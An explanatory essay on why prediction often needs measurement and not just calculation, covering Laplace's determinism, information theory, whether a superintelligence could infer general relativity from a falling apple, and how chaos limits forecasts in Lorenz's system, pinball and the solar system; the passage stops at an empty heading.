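# What must be measured: chaos, computational irreducibility and contingent parameters as limits on prediction

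## What a prediction needs: laws, constants, a starting state and a calculation

Scientists can find the value of a quantity by calculating it or measuring it. Astronomers calculate the times of eclipses years ahead. A chemist who wants to know how strongly a new drug binds to its target usually measures it in the laboratory, even though the physics involved is well understood. Calculation cannot always replace measurement because there are limits on prediction. These include chaos, in which small differences in a system's starting condition grow until forecasts fail; computational irreducibility, in which no method can predict a process's outcome with much less work than simulating each step; and contingent parameters, which are numbers that the known laws leave open and that people must learn from observation. A fast enough reasoner could overcome some of these limits, but others would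 remain however intelligent it was.

Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic picture of a reasoner without limits in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and that can analyse these data. For this intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". He held that a molecule of air follows its path as lawfully as a planet does, and that the only difference between them "comes from our ignorance".

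Laplace's imagined intelligence knows the laws and the constants in them, such as the strength of gravity. Laplace did not list the constants separately because they come with the forces. The intelligence also knows the state of the world at one moment, including speeds and directions of motion as well as positions, and can carry out a calculation of any length. Even then, the future follows only if the laws allow just one. Marij van Strien (2014), in *On the origins and foundations of Laplacian determinism*, points out that Laplace never proved this from mechanics, and could not have, because the theorem he needed came later. He relied instead on the philosophical principle that nothing happens without a sufficient reason.

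In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that unlimited thinking does not bring unlimited skill in dealing with the world. They trace the common assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine could excel at anything to Laplace's passage about an intelligence that could predict the future. If many experiments are unavoidable, more intelligence speeds up science less than it speeds up thought. For example, if a research project spends half its time on thought and half on experiments, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster finishes the project only about twice as fast, unless better thinking also cuts the number of experiments.

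### A dropped ball

Suppose someone drops a steel ball from a balcony 20 metres above the street. The law of free fall is h = ½gt², where h is the height, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. Solving for the time gives t = √(2h/g). With g at 9.81 metres per second squared, the ball lands after 2.02 seconds.

Without a value for the constant g, someone who knows the law can still work out that a ball dropped from four times the height takes twice as long to fall, but cannot calculate either time in seconds. The value of g also varies slightly by location, from about 9.764 m/s² on Nevado Huascarán, a mountain in Peru, to about 9.834 m/s² at the surface of the Arctic Ocean. As a result, the same 20-metre drop takes seven thousandths of a second longer on the mountain.

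One could instead calculate g from Newton's law of gravitation, which gives it as GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass and r is its radius. But physicists first got a good value for the Earth's mass by measuring G and g and working backwards, so using that value to calculate g is circular. One can avoid this by working out the strength of the Earth's pull from the Moon's orbit. That would be a first-principles calculation in the sense used here, which means working out a quantity from accepted laws and a few measured constants, without fitting to measurements of that quantity. It still requires measurements of the Moon and of the Earth's radius. G is a contingent parameter, since no known law gives its value. The value of g is a system-specific constant, a number that describes one particular thing, in this case a place on one planet.

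The prediction also needs the ball's starting state. If the person on the balcony judges the height by eye and could be off by a metre either way, the predicted time is uncertain by about a twentieth of a second each way. If they give the ball a slight downward push, of one metre per second, it lands a tenth of a second early. A 5% error in the height causes only a 2.5% error in the time, whereas in chaotic systems errors grow. The description of the state also has to be complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* notes that it needs an "and nothing else" clause, which for the ball rules out a gust of wind or a passing bird. Predicting exactly what happens on Earth a month from now would strictly require the state of everything within a light-month, since light from that far away could arrive in time to affect the outcome.

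Replacing the steel ball with a table-tennis ball shows why a prediction needs the right law. Air resistance stops the table-tennis ball from falling faster than about 9 metres per second, so it takes roughly 2.9 seconds to land from the balcony instead of 2.0. Suppose the only data anyone had were drops of table-tennis balls from ten centimetres. At that height, the law with air resistance and the law without it differ by about 0.3 thousandths of a second, far less than a hand-held stopwatch can show. Both laws fit the data, but their predictions for the balcony differ by almost a second. Nobody could work out which law is right from the stopwatch readings alone, though someone who already knew about air from other sources could make a good guess.

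That leaves the calculation, which for the steel ball is one square root. Laplace's own example, the return of a comet, needed a much longer one. Edmond Halley had predicted that the comet of 1682 would return around the turn of 1758 to 1759, but Jupiter and Saturn pull the comet off its course, and no short formula gives the size of the delay. Alexis Clairaut worked it out by what Laplace called "immense calculations" and put the comet's closest approach to the Sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace counted this as verified, although the comet was about three weeks early. Had the arithmetic taken Clairaut a year longer, the comet would have returned before he finished.

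### Four reasons to measure

Each ingredient that can go missing is a reason why someone might have to measure a quantity and not calculate it:

1. The data do not fix the law. Two or more laws fit everything observed so far and disagree about the case in question.
2. The law is settled, but it contains constants whose values it leaves open.
3. Law and constants are settled, but nobody knows the state precisely enough.
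4. Everything needed is in hand, but the calculation takes too long, and looking is quicker.

The length of the calculation is a limit on computing. A faster machine or a better method can reduce it, and it does not affect Laplace's intelligence. The laws, the constants and the starting state are limits on information, which Laplace assumed his intelligence already had. A reasoner with the same unlimited power to calculate, but with only the stopwatch readings from ten centimetres, would be held back by the same missing information as everyone else.

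In two extreme cases, more measurement may not supply the missing information. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that some processes fit a deterministic law and a random one equally well "no matter how many observations are made". Others dispute his philosophical conclusion, because a process that looks random at one level of detail can look orderly at a finer one. The second case is quantum mechanics, where on many interpretations, though not all, even a complete description of the present gives only probabilities for what comes next. If those interpretations are right, the information about which outcome will occur does not exist beforehand, and the only way to get it is to wait and look.

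### Measuring what a reasoner does not know

Information theory provides a way to measure missing information. A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns to the possibilities before seeing new data, and a posterior is the updated set afterward. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Claude Shannon (1948) measured the uncertainty in such a set by its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility and the sum runs over all of them. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain and greatest when all are equally likely.

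Suppose a physicist in a windowless laboratory knows only that it is in Oslo, Helsinki, Kuala Lumpur or Singapore. With a prior probability of one quarter for each city, the entropy is 2 bits. To three decimals, g is 9.825 m/s² in Oslo and Helsinki and 9.776 m/s² in Kuala Lumpur and Singapore. The laboratory has a crude instrument that reports only "high" or "low" gravity and is right nine times in ten. After a "high" reading, the posterior probability is 45% for each northern city and 5% for each southern one. The entropy is now about 1.47 bits, so the reading provided about half a bit of information. A second, independent "high" reading reduces the entropy to about 1.1 bits.

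More readings bring the remaining uncertainty closer to 1 bit but never below it, because the instrument cannot distinguish Oslo from Helsinki. Averaging the readings, plotting them or analysing them on a more powerful computer does not help, because of the data-processing inequality. If X is the unknown (the city), Y the data and Z anything computed from the data alone, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Yao Xie's lecture notes on information theory at Duke University summarize the result as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". To get the last bit, the physicist needs a different measurement, such as a reading from a finer instrument or a look outside.

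A single reading can also leave a reasoner less sure than before. If the instrument had followed its first "high" with a "low", the physicist would be back to four equally likely possibilities and 2 bits of uncertainty. Shannon showed that, averaged over the possible readings, an experiment never raises the uncertainty about the thing in question, and lowers it unless the result is independent of that thing.

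These results assume that the reasoner has already drawn every conclusion the data allow. No real reasoner has, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. One example is the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. If the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million, the output contains at most 128 bits of uncertainty by Shannon's measure. A reasoner with unlimited computing time who knew the program could try every seed, find the one that fits the first stretch of output and predict the rest. Finzi and colleagues prove, under the standard cryptographic assumption that secure generators exist, that for an observer with a realistic limit on computing time the uncertainty is almost as large as the string is long. Such an observer has the exact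 law and lacks only the time to use it, but still has to observe each new digit to learn what it is.

A reasoner that already has the premises can also gain by working out their conclusions. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started with only the rules and no human games. Its training added almost no information in Shannon's sense, yet it reached superhuman play and, by Finzi and colleagues' account, learned megabytes of strategy. The rules of chess are the complete law and the starting position is the exact state, so better play required only computation. Few sciences have both a complete law and an exact state, and how close a field comes to having them largely determines how much it would gain from more intelligence alone.

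### Exact outcomes and statistics

How much information a prediction needs depends on what is being predicted. We can predict that about half of a thousand fair tosses will come up heads without knowing anything about the thumb or the coin's spin. Predicting the next toss requires knowing the exact state, but it is possible when that state is controlled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies in which coins tossed from the same starting state, shielded from outside interference, landed the same way each time.

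Many of the predictions people want are statistical. An insurer needs to predict the number of house fires in a year, but not their addresses. Chaos rules out exact forecasts beyond a certain time, but useful statistical forecasts are often still possible. However, Heninger and Johnson describe some chaotic systems whose long-run statistics change unpredictably, and others that settle into different patterns of behaviour depending on how they start. A reasoner may be unable to forecast even the averages for such systems.

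### Recorded measurements and new ones

Saying that a quantity "has to be measured" can mean either that someone must have measured it at some point or that someone must measure it now. Only the second requires a new experiment. Halley found the pattern in the comet's returns from existing records of sightings in 1531, 1607 and 1682, and the new observation in 1759 served as a check on his result.

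Existing records can now also replace many new measurements of g. *New ultrahigh-resolution picture of Earth's gravity field* (Hirt, Claessens and colleagues, 2013) combined satellite and ground measurements with terrain maps and a great deal of computing to estimate gravity at points about 200 metres apart, over all land within 60 degrees of the equator. No one had measured gravity directly at most of those points. A person or an AI system that needs to predict how long a ball will take to fall in Kuala Lumpur can look up an estimate of g without taking a measurement there.

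How long a measurement stays useful depends on how quickly the measured quantity changes. The value of g at a given spot barely changes in a lifetime, so one good measurement can be used for decades. Measurements of the air above the same spot are out of date within hours, which is why weather services send up new balloons every day.

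## How much can be inferred from very little data

If a better reasoner could get much more out of existing measurements, it would need fewer new ones. *That Alien Message*, a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), makes an extreme case for this. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, with each change carrying one bit. After about a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a picture of an unfamiliar kind of space. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and physicists spend the decades between them working out which laws of motion would produce what they see. They have to revise their theory after the third picture, which is the first to show acceleration. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

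Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein fell far short of using his data efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as curved space and time, by the third frame. It might rank Newton's theory higher, but general relativity would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". He added that it might even guess general relativity from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

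How much data a reasoner needs depends on what it has to achieve. Inventing general relativity as a hypothesis takes no data. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it, and a reasoner with unlimited time could list every theory short enough to write down. Ranking general relativity near the top of that list requires some reason to prefer it to the others. Using it to steer a spacecraft, for example, requires confidence in the theory and values for the strength of gravity and the masses of the planets.

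The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied to Yudkowsky in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He took Yudkowsky to mean that the reasoner would rank the theories highly, and argued that the frames give it no reason to.

### What three frames show

The first few frames provide a lot of information. As titotal grants, two pictures of a slightly rotated apple could be enough to infer a solid three-dimensional object, because markings near its centre shift further than those near its edge, while some disappear on one side and new ones appear on the other. With a third frame, the reasoner can also calculate acceleration. If the apple's heights in three equally spaced frames are h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the time between frames is Δt, its acceleration is (h₃ − 2h₂ + h₁)/Δt², assuming the acceleration is constant. Any three heights fit some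 constant acceleration, so the reasoner needs a fourth frame to check that assumption. It also needs the frame rate and the apple's size to convert the result from pixels per frame squared to metres per second squared.

Newton also claimed that all masses attract each other. To see whether a webcam could detect this, titotal considers two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. The force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. He gives the acceleration as about 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s², but dividing the force by the mass gives 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, about ten times more. Even at the corrected value, the motion is too small for a webcam to detect. With no other forces acting, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. In the fifteenth of a second that three frames cover at 30 frames per second, it would move less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple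 with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times the force of attraction. Averaging over many videos might not help either, since two apples side by side alter the airflow between them, which could make them drift together.

A reasoner that saw the two apples fall side by side without approaching each other would have some evidence against Newtonian gravity. To keep the theory, it would have to assume an off-screen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view, with its centre millions of metres away. titotal lists simpler explanations. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground could exert a constant force on everything, objects could respond to an unseen property like electric charge, or they could accelerate unless something stops them. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that several theories fit the data and the data are not enough to choose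 between them.

Even a reasoner that guessed that masses attract could not tell how the force depends on distance, because under the inverse-square law an apple's acceleration changes by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder, since their predictions for a falling apple differ by at most about one part in a billion. Astronomers could tell the theories apart because Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and because starlight passing close to the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. The blade of grass is no better evidence, because its shape depends on its stiffness and weight, which the picture does not show.

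In 1798, Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, using equipment he set up to exclude other influences. No amount of footage of apples in an orchard could replace this experiment. He hung a light beam with a small ball at each end from a thin wire, so that the Earth's pull acted along the wire and did not turn the beam. He placed lead balls of about 160 kg near the small ones. Replacing one of titotal's apples with such a ball would make the force 1,600 times stronger. An enclosure kept out draughts, and moving the large balls to the other side reversed the twist, which showed that they were causing it.

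### Can simplicity replace data?

Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim answer that a reasoner can treat some of the surviving theories as more likely than others. Yudkowsky had in mind Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and halves a program's prior probability for each additional bit of length. By one rough estimate, the basic laws of physics fit into less than a kilobyte, while a few images contain megabytes, so there could be enough data to pick out the right laws.

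The inverse-square law also looks less arbitrary to a reasoner that has worked out that space has three dimensions. The area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius, so an influence that spreads out evenly weakens with the square of the distance. General relativity may not be much more complicated than Newton's theory for someone who already knows the mathematics of curved spaces, and it reduces to Newton's law when gravity is weak. This is a good argument that a reasoner would consider both theories, but a much weaker one about how it would rank them, because Einstein's reasons for finding his theory natural came largely from electromagnetism and the speed of light, and the frames show neither well. A webcam records only three brightness values at each point, for red, green and blue, which is far too few to reconstruct a spectrum.

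Another difficulty is that a hypothesis has to predict pixels. Besides the laws of physics, the program must describe a camera, a planet and an apple, and this description could be much longer than the laws. A program that has cruder physics but predicts the pixels more directly, such as "the red patch speeds up by 22 pixels per frame", could be shorter overall. Defenders reply that the extra description might fit into a megabyte, in which case a longer and more varied video would be enough, but both sides are guessing at these lengths.

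titotal ends with a trick: his own pictures of the apple and the grass were computer graphics, and the software behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner that confidently inferred general relativity from them would have been right about our universe, but it would have got there through its prior.

### What the prior contributes

The data-processing inequality limits what a reasoner can compute from the data alone. A real reasoner also has background knowledge, B, and can compute with that too. With X again as the unknown, Y as the data and Z as the result of the computation, the limit becomes

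I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;B) + I(X;Y|B).

The first term on the right is what background knowledge already reveals about the unknown, and the second is what the data add. Anyone who claims that a quantity "has to be measured" is therefore assuming that the first term is small, which has to be checked case by case.

A single webcam frame reveals little about the value of the gravitational constant G. The first four digits of G amount to only about 13 bits of information, and an uncompressed frame of 1280 by 720 pixels contains 22 million. But almost none of those 22 million bits depend on G separately from the Earth's mass and radius, which the reasoner does not know either. Yudkowsky accepts this limit himself, writing that a bit gives no information about a quantity it is not correlated with. A preference for simple theories does not supply the digits, because no known simple rule produces them. The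 same is true of most constants of particle physics.

For a current AI model, the first term can be large. Given three frames of a falling apple, it can recognise the apple and recall from its training text that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 m/s². It doesn't need to measure this acceleration because its background knowledge includes other people's measurements.

### How many readings a good prior saves

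Suppose a reasoner now knows the frame rate and the scale of the picture, and wants to measure g. The camera takes 30 frames per second, each pixel covers half a millimetre, and the reasoner can locate the apple to within half a pixel. One three-frame drop then gives g with a typical error, σ, of about 0.5 m/s². If the errors are independent, averaging n drops reduces the error to σ/√n. A hundred drops reduce it to 0.05 m/s² and ten thousand to 0.005, so each further digit requires a hundred times as many drops.

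If the reasoner's prior has a typical error τ, and both the prior and the noise follow bell curves, the error after n drops is 1/√(1/τ² + n/σ²). The prior therefore provides as much information as (σ/τ)² drops. If a reasoner knows only that g is probably within 100 m/s² of some guess, its prior adds almost nothing. Its first drop provides about 7.6 bits of information, and the next 9,999 together provide only 6.6. Someone who knows that the apple is falling near the Earth's surface might start with an error of 0.02 m/s², which is equivalent to 625 drops. That greatly reduces the number of drops needed for a rough estimate, but it only reduces the 10,000 needed for an error of 0.005 m/s² to 9,375. A gravity map accurate to 0.001 m/s² would make all of them unnecessary.

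With noise of this kind, statisticians can show using Fisher information that no unbiased formula beats the plain average. A superintelligence limited to the same recordings and the same prior would therefore do no better than a student. It could, however, choose better recordings. Using three frames a tenth of a second apart instead of a thirtieth reduces the error ninefold, as much as recording 81 times as many drops would. It could also look for errors that averaging does not reduce. If the camera's clock is off by 1%, every estimate of g is off by about 2%, or 0.2 m/s², which after half a dozen drops is larger than the random error in the average.

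### Einstein's data

The history of general relativity seems to support Yudkowsky, because Einstein had little new data. Zahavy (2026) points out in *LLMs can't jump* that Newton's theory of gravity fit the observations of the time well. The one known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that changed its theories only to reduce prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce.

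On Zahavy's account, Einstein got his axioms from a thought experiment. Someone in a closed box accelerating through empty space would see released objects "fall" together, just as they do on Earth. Einstein took as a principle that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. titotal's spaceship example relies on the same ambiguity, since nobody could distinguish the two from a video of a falling apple alone. Einstein still needed years to find the right equations. In 1912–13 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann dropped a nearly correct candidate because they wrongly believed that it did not reduce to Newton's law. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915. A faster reasoner could have saved much of that time without new experiments.

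Einstein had little new data, but he could draw on a great deal of older data. He knew Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, both of which rested on generations of experiments. Loránd Eötvös had shown to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to acceleration matches the pull of gravity on it, and without that match the thought experiment would have failed. Einstein could check his theory against existing records of Mercury's orbit, and astronomers measured the bending of starlight only after he had published.

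The history of Einstein's earlier theory, special relativity, also shows that a puzzling result can have more than one possible explanation. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed in 1887 to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shrink in the direction of their motion by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein's theory fitted the same result without an ether.

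Zahavy concludes that large language models are "structurally incapable" of inventing such axioms because they lack the physical sense of the world needed to run thought experiments. The argument rests on one historical case. It is also about language models, so it does not bear on Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner.

### Models trained only on old texts

Researchers have begun to test directly how much can be inferred from very little data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a current model to forget later knowledge does not reliably remove it, so the model has to be trained only on texts from 1911 or earlier.

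Early results are mostly failures. Zhang Jiaxin's (张佳欣, 2026) newspaper report on whether AI can make Einstein-style breakthroughs, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that an independent researcher trained on text from before 1900. The researcher gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and even Einstein's thought experiment with the accelerating box. One of its outputs described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of the time it imitated the style of old physics without making sense of the evidence, even though the prompt included the step that Zahavy considers hardest.

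Language models trained only on old text are too weak for their failures to show much about what the data contain. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from 1700 to 1913. On the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, it answered 27.9% correctly, while guessing gives about 25%. A model trained on pre-1900 text scored 23.9%, and a smaller modern one scored 51.6%. Unfamiliar modern wording may explain some of the gap, but a model at this level would probably fail to derive general relativity even if the old texts contained everything it needed.

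Successes would also be hard to interpret, because wrong dates and later editorial notes in scanned books can let modern facts into the training text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters trained on text from before 1931, and describes such models as free of contamination by construction. But Luo and colleagues report that talkie correctly names the US president of 1936, and Zhang reports that it sometimes answers questions about the 1950s. A cleaner sign of ability is that models trained on pre-1931 text wrote some correct programs in Python, a modern programming language, after Levine and colleagues showed them a few examples.

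A model can also fail when the data are sufficient. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something from the orbits, but produced a different and incorrect law for each system. More observations of the same kind might not have fixed this, but a better reasoner could have found the single law in the existing data. A capable model trained on the world's knowledge up to 1911 would be a fairer test of how much such reasoning can add. However, it would start with far more than three frames of an apple, including Eötvös's experiments and centuries of planetary observations.

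## Chaos: why more precise measurement buys little extra foresight

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially until the forecast fails, so measuring ten times more precisely only makes the forecast last a fixed amount of time longer. For the steel ball on the balcony, by contrast, measuring the height ten times more precisely makes the predicted landing time ten times more precise.

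In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially while the system stays within a limited range, without settling into a steady state or a repeating cycle. A growing error therefore eventually covers the whole range of outcomes. Exponential growth alone does not make a system chaotic, since two savings accounts that start a penny apart also move apart exponentially, yet both balances are easy to predict.

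### How long a forecast lasts

Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the starting state is off by a small amount δ₀. After a time t, the error is on average

δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt),

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical states move apart. A system with three variables has three exponents, one for each independent direction an error can take. The largest soon dominates, because almost any error lies partly in that direction. If Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, setting δ(T) = Δ and taking logarithms gives

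T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Each tenfold improvement in measurement therefore adds (ln 10)/λ to T, however precise the measurement already was. An error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in a time 1/λ, called the Lyapunov time. When Δ is as large as the system's ordinary variations, T is the prediction horizon, after which a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run statistics.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the standard example in 1963. It is a simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

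dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x is the speed at which the fluid circulates, and y and z describe temperature differences within it. The circulation reverses direction at irregular intervals. The largest exponent is about 0.906 per model time unit, so each further decimal digit of precision extends the forecast by about 2.5 time units. Since x ranges from roughly −20 to 20, an error of 1 in x is a reasonable tolerance.

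| Error in the starting state | Time until the error reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 7.6 |
| 0.000001 | 15.2 |
| 0.000000001 | 22.9 |

Reducing the error from a thousandth to a billionth requires instruments a million times more precise but only triples the length of the forecast. The exponent is an average, so some forecasts last longer than the formula gives and others fail sooner. The formula also holds for models that learn the system from data. In *Certified World Models* (2026), the forecast horizon of a neural network trained on Lorenz's system grew in proportion to the logarithm of the precision, at the rate the formula gives.

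### How much new information a forecaster needs

In one simple chaotic system, each step doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this moves every digit one place to the left and discards the first, so 0.1011 becomes 0.011. Each step therefore uses up one digit of what was measured. Someone who has measured the first 20 binary digits can say something about the next 19 results, but later results depend only on unmeasured digits. To keep tracking the number with the same precision, they need one new bit at every step. Errors double at each step, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2 per step, which equals one bit.

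For Lorenz's system, dividing 0.906 by ln 2 gives about 1.3 bits per time unit. If a system has several positive exponents, Pesin's identity adds them up:

h = Σ λᵢ, summed over the positive exponents,

where h is the entropy rate, the average rate at which watching the system provides information that its past did not. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. Negative exponents do not count, because errors in those directions shrink on their own.

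*On the relation between topological entropy and restoration entropy* (Kawan, 2018) gives the conditions for the identity. The law of motion must be smooth and reversible, and the system must stay within a bounded space. If the exponents differ from place to place, their sum is averaged over the states the system visits. The identity then holds exactly when the system's long-run statistics are spread smoothly along the directions in which errors grow. Mathematicians call such statistics an SRB measure, after Sinai, Ruelle and Bowen, and *Measure theory through dynamical eyes* (2012) notes that some systems do not have one. Without it, the sum of the exponents is only an upper limit on h.

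To be sure of tracking the system along every possible path, a forecaster may need data at a higher rate than h. Kawan explains that the minimum rate for this is the topological entropy, the highest entropy rate that any long-run statistics of the system could give. Keeping the error small at all times usually takes an even higher rate. A forecaster with perfect knowledge of the equations and unlimited computing power would need just as much new data.

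### Pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how quickly errors grow when a ball bounces between three round discs. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between them, L, are 5 cm wide. The ball moves without friction and bounces perfectly.

Suppose the ball's path would miss the centre of a disc by a distance b. It strikes the disc at an angle θ from the head-on point, where b = R sin θ. A second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to the side, strikes the disc dθ further round, where db = R cos θ dθ. The surface there is tilted by dθ relative to the first point, and reflection doubles the difference, so the two paths leave at an angle of 2dθ to each other. By the next disc they are at least 2L dθ apart, which is at least (2L/R) db. With these dimensions, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5.

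If a player can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, its path is predictable for about three bounces. An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so the ball could miss a disc it should have hit in the centre.

Quantum mechanics allows a steel ball's position to be fixed much more precisely than the width of an atom, which Heninger treats as the limit. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely position and momentum can both be fixed, but a heavy ball can have a very small uncertainty in both position and speed. For an 80-gram pinball moving at one metre per second, the unavoidable error is roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. Gravitational-wave detectors already measure even smaller movements of 40-kilogram mirrors. The seven extra digits of precision add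 only ten bounces, so the quantum limit is about 22 bounces instead of 12. In a real machine, vibrating atoms on the surfaces of the discs would probably spoil the forecast before it reached that limit.

A quantum calculation does not avoid this limit. Heninger explains that the wave describing the ball spreads out at the same rate as the ordinary error. Eventually it covers the whole table and gives only probabilities for where the ball will be.

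On the pinball table, the sum of the exponents also exceeds the entropy rate. After each bounce, a ball that stays among the discs can hit only one of two others next, so a record of its route contains at most one bit per bounce. Errors grow by at least 2.3 bits per bounce. The figures differ because most balls launched very close to a long-lasting path soon escape.

### The solar system

Planets move under well-known laws, and astronomers can measure their positions very precisely, but their orbits are chaotic too. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) gives a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years for the inner planets. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows to 150 metres after 10 million years, and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years. At this rate, reducing the initial error from 15 metres to 15 millimetres would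 extend the forecast by 30 million years.

Asteroids make even that gain impossible for the eccentricity of the Earth's orbit, which describes how far the orbit departs from a circle. *Strong chaos induced by close encounters with Ceres and Vesta* (2011) reports Lyapunov times of only 28,900 years for Ceres and 14,282 for Vesta, because large asteroids repeatedly pass close to each other. These encounters can't be predicted far ahead and slightly disturb the planets, so nobody can calculate the Earth's eccentricity precisely beyond about 60 million years. Reducing the error in the asteroids' positions from 15 metres to 1.5 millimetres would not change this limit, according to Paris Observatory's *Strong chaos induced by Ceres and Vesta* (2011). By the horizon formula, following Vesta for 60 million years would require knowing its starting position to about 1,800 decimal digits. Lorenz argued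 in 1969 that small disturbances in the atmosphere limit forecasts of large weather systems in a similar way.

Chaos also limits calculations of the past. Geologists date rock layers by matching them to calculated changes in the Earth's orbit, but *Applying Astronomical Solutions and Milanković Forcing in the Earth Sciences* (2024) notes that chaos prevents a fully calibrated timescale beyond about 50 million years ago. For older periods, geologists must rely more on the rocks themselves.

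Astronomers can still estimate probabilities for the distant future. Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated 2,501 futures of the solar system over 5 billion years, all consistent with present measurements. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit stretched enough for the planet to hit Venus or the Sun. *Reduced solar quadrupole moment compensates for lack of asteroids* (2025) notes that a difference of a few centimetres in Mercury's starting position can decide whether it stays in the solar system.

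The orbits of the inner planets have a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years, yet they usually survive for billions. Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar calculated all the Lyapunov exponents of these orbits in *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (2023) and found timescales ranging from about 5 million to about 500 million years. Certain combinations of orbital properties change very slowly and keep the orbits from drifting too far. A single system can therefore have different prediction horizons for different quantities, and a forecaster may be able to predict the ones that matter long after the others become unpredictable.

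### Molecules and pressure

Errors grow much faster in a gas than on a pinball table. A molecule of air travels nearly 200 times its own width between collisions, so by Heninger's reasoning each collision multiplies an error several hundredfold. Ten more decimal digits of precision would extend a forecast of its path by about four collisions, which take less than a billionth of a second.

Yet the pressure of the gas is easy to predict. Sornette and Osorio (2010) use this example in *Prediction* to show the value of coarse-graining, describing a system by averages or groups of variables and dropping the fine detail. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, gives the pressure p from the volume V, the amount of gas n in moles, the temperature T and a constant R. One mole of gas at 25°C in a 24.5-litre box has a pressure of about 101,000 pascals, wherever its molecules are.

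This works because pressure averages over an enormous number of impacts, whose variations almost cancel out, and because pressure depends only on quantities that stay constant in a sealed, insulated box. But averaging does not always remove chaos. Wind is also an average over the motion of many molecules, and it is still chaotic.

### Chaos, randomness, ignorance and hard calculations

A chaotic system can be completely deterministic, meaning that it would do the same thing every time it started in exactly the same state. Two identical radioactive atoms, by contrast, can decay at different times on many interpretations of quantum mechanics. In practice, chaos and randomness often occur together, because chaos can amplify random events among atoms until their effects are visible.

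More precise measurement extends prediction much further when errors grow steadily. If a clock runs slightly fast by an unknown amount, the error in its reading grows at a constant rate. Measuring the clock's rate ten times more precisely lets its owner rely on it for ten times as long, whereas in a chaotic system each tenfold improvement in precision extends the forecast by the same fixed time.

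Chaotic systems can be easy to calculate. An ordinary laptop can run Lorenz's equations, and the doubling rule has a shortcut that avoids simulating every step. To find the result after a million steps, one multiplies the starting number by 2 to the power of a million and keeps the fractional part. But that result depends entirely on the starting number's binary digits after the millionth, which no measurement could supply. Computational irreducibility is a different problem, in which a process is hard to calculate even if its starting state is known exactly.

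### When even the statistics are hard to predict

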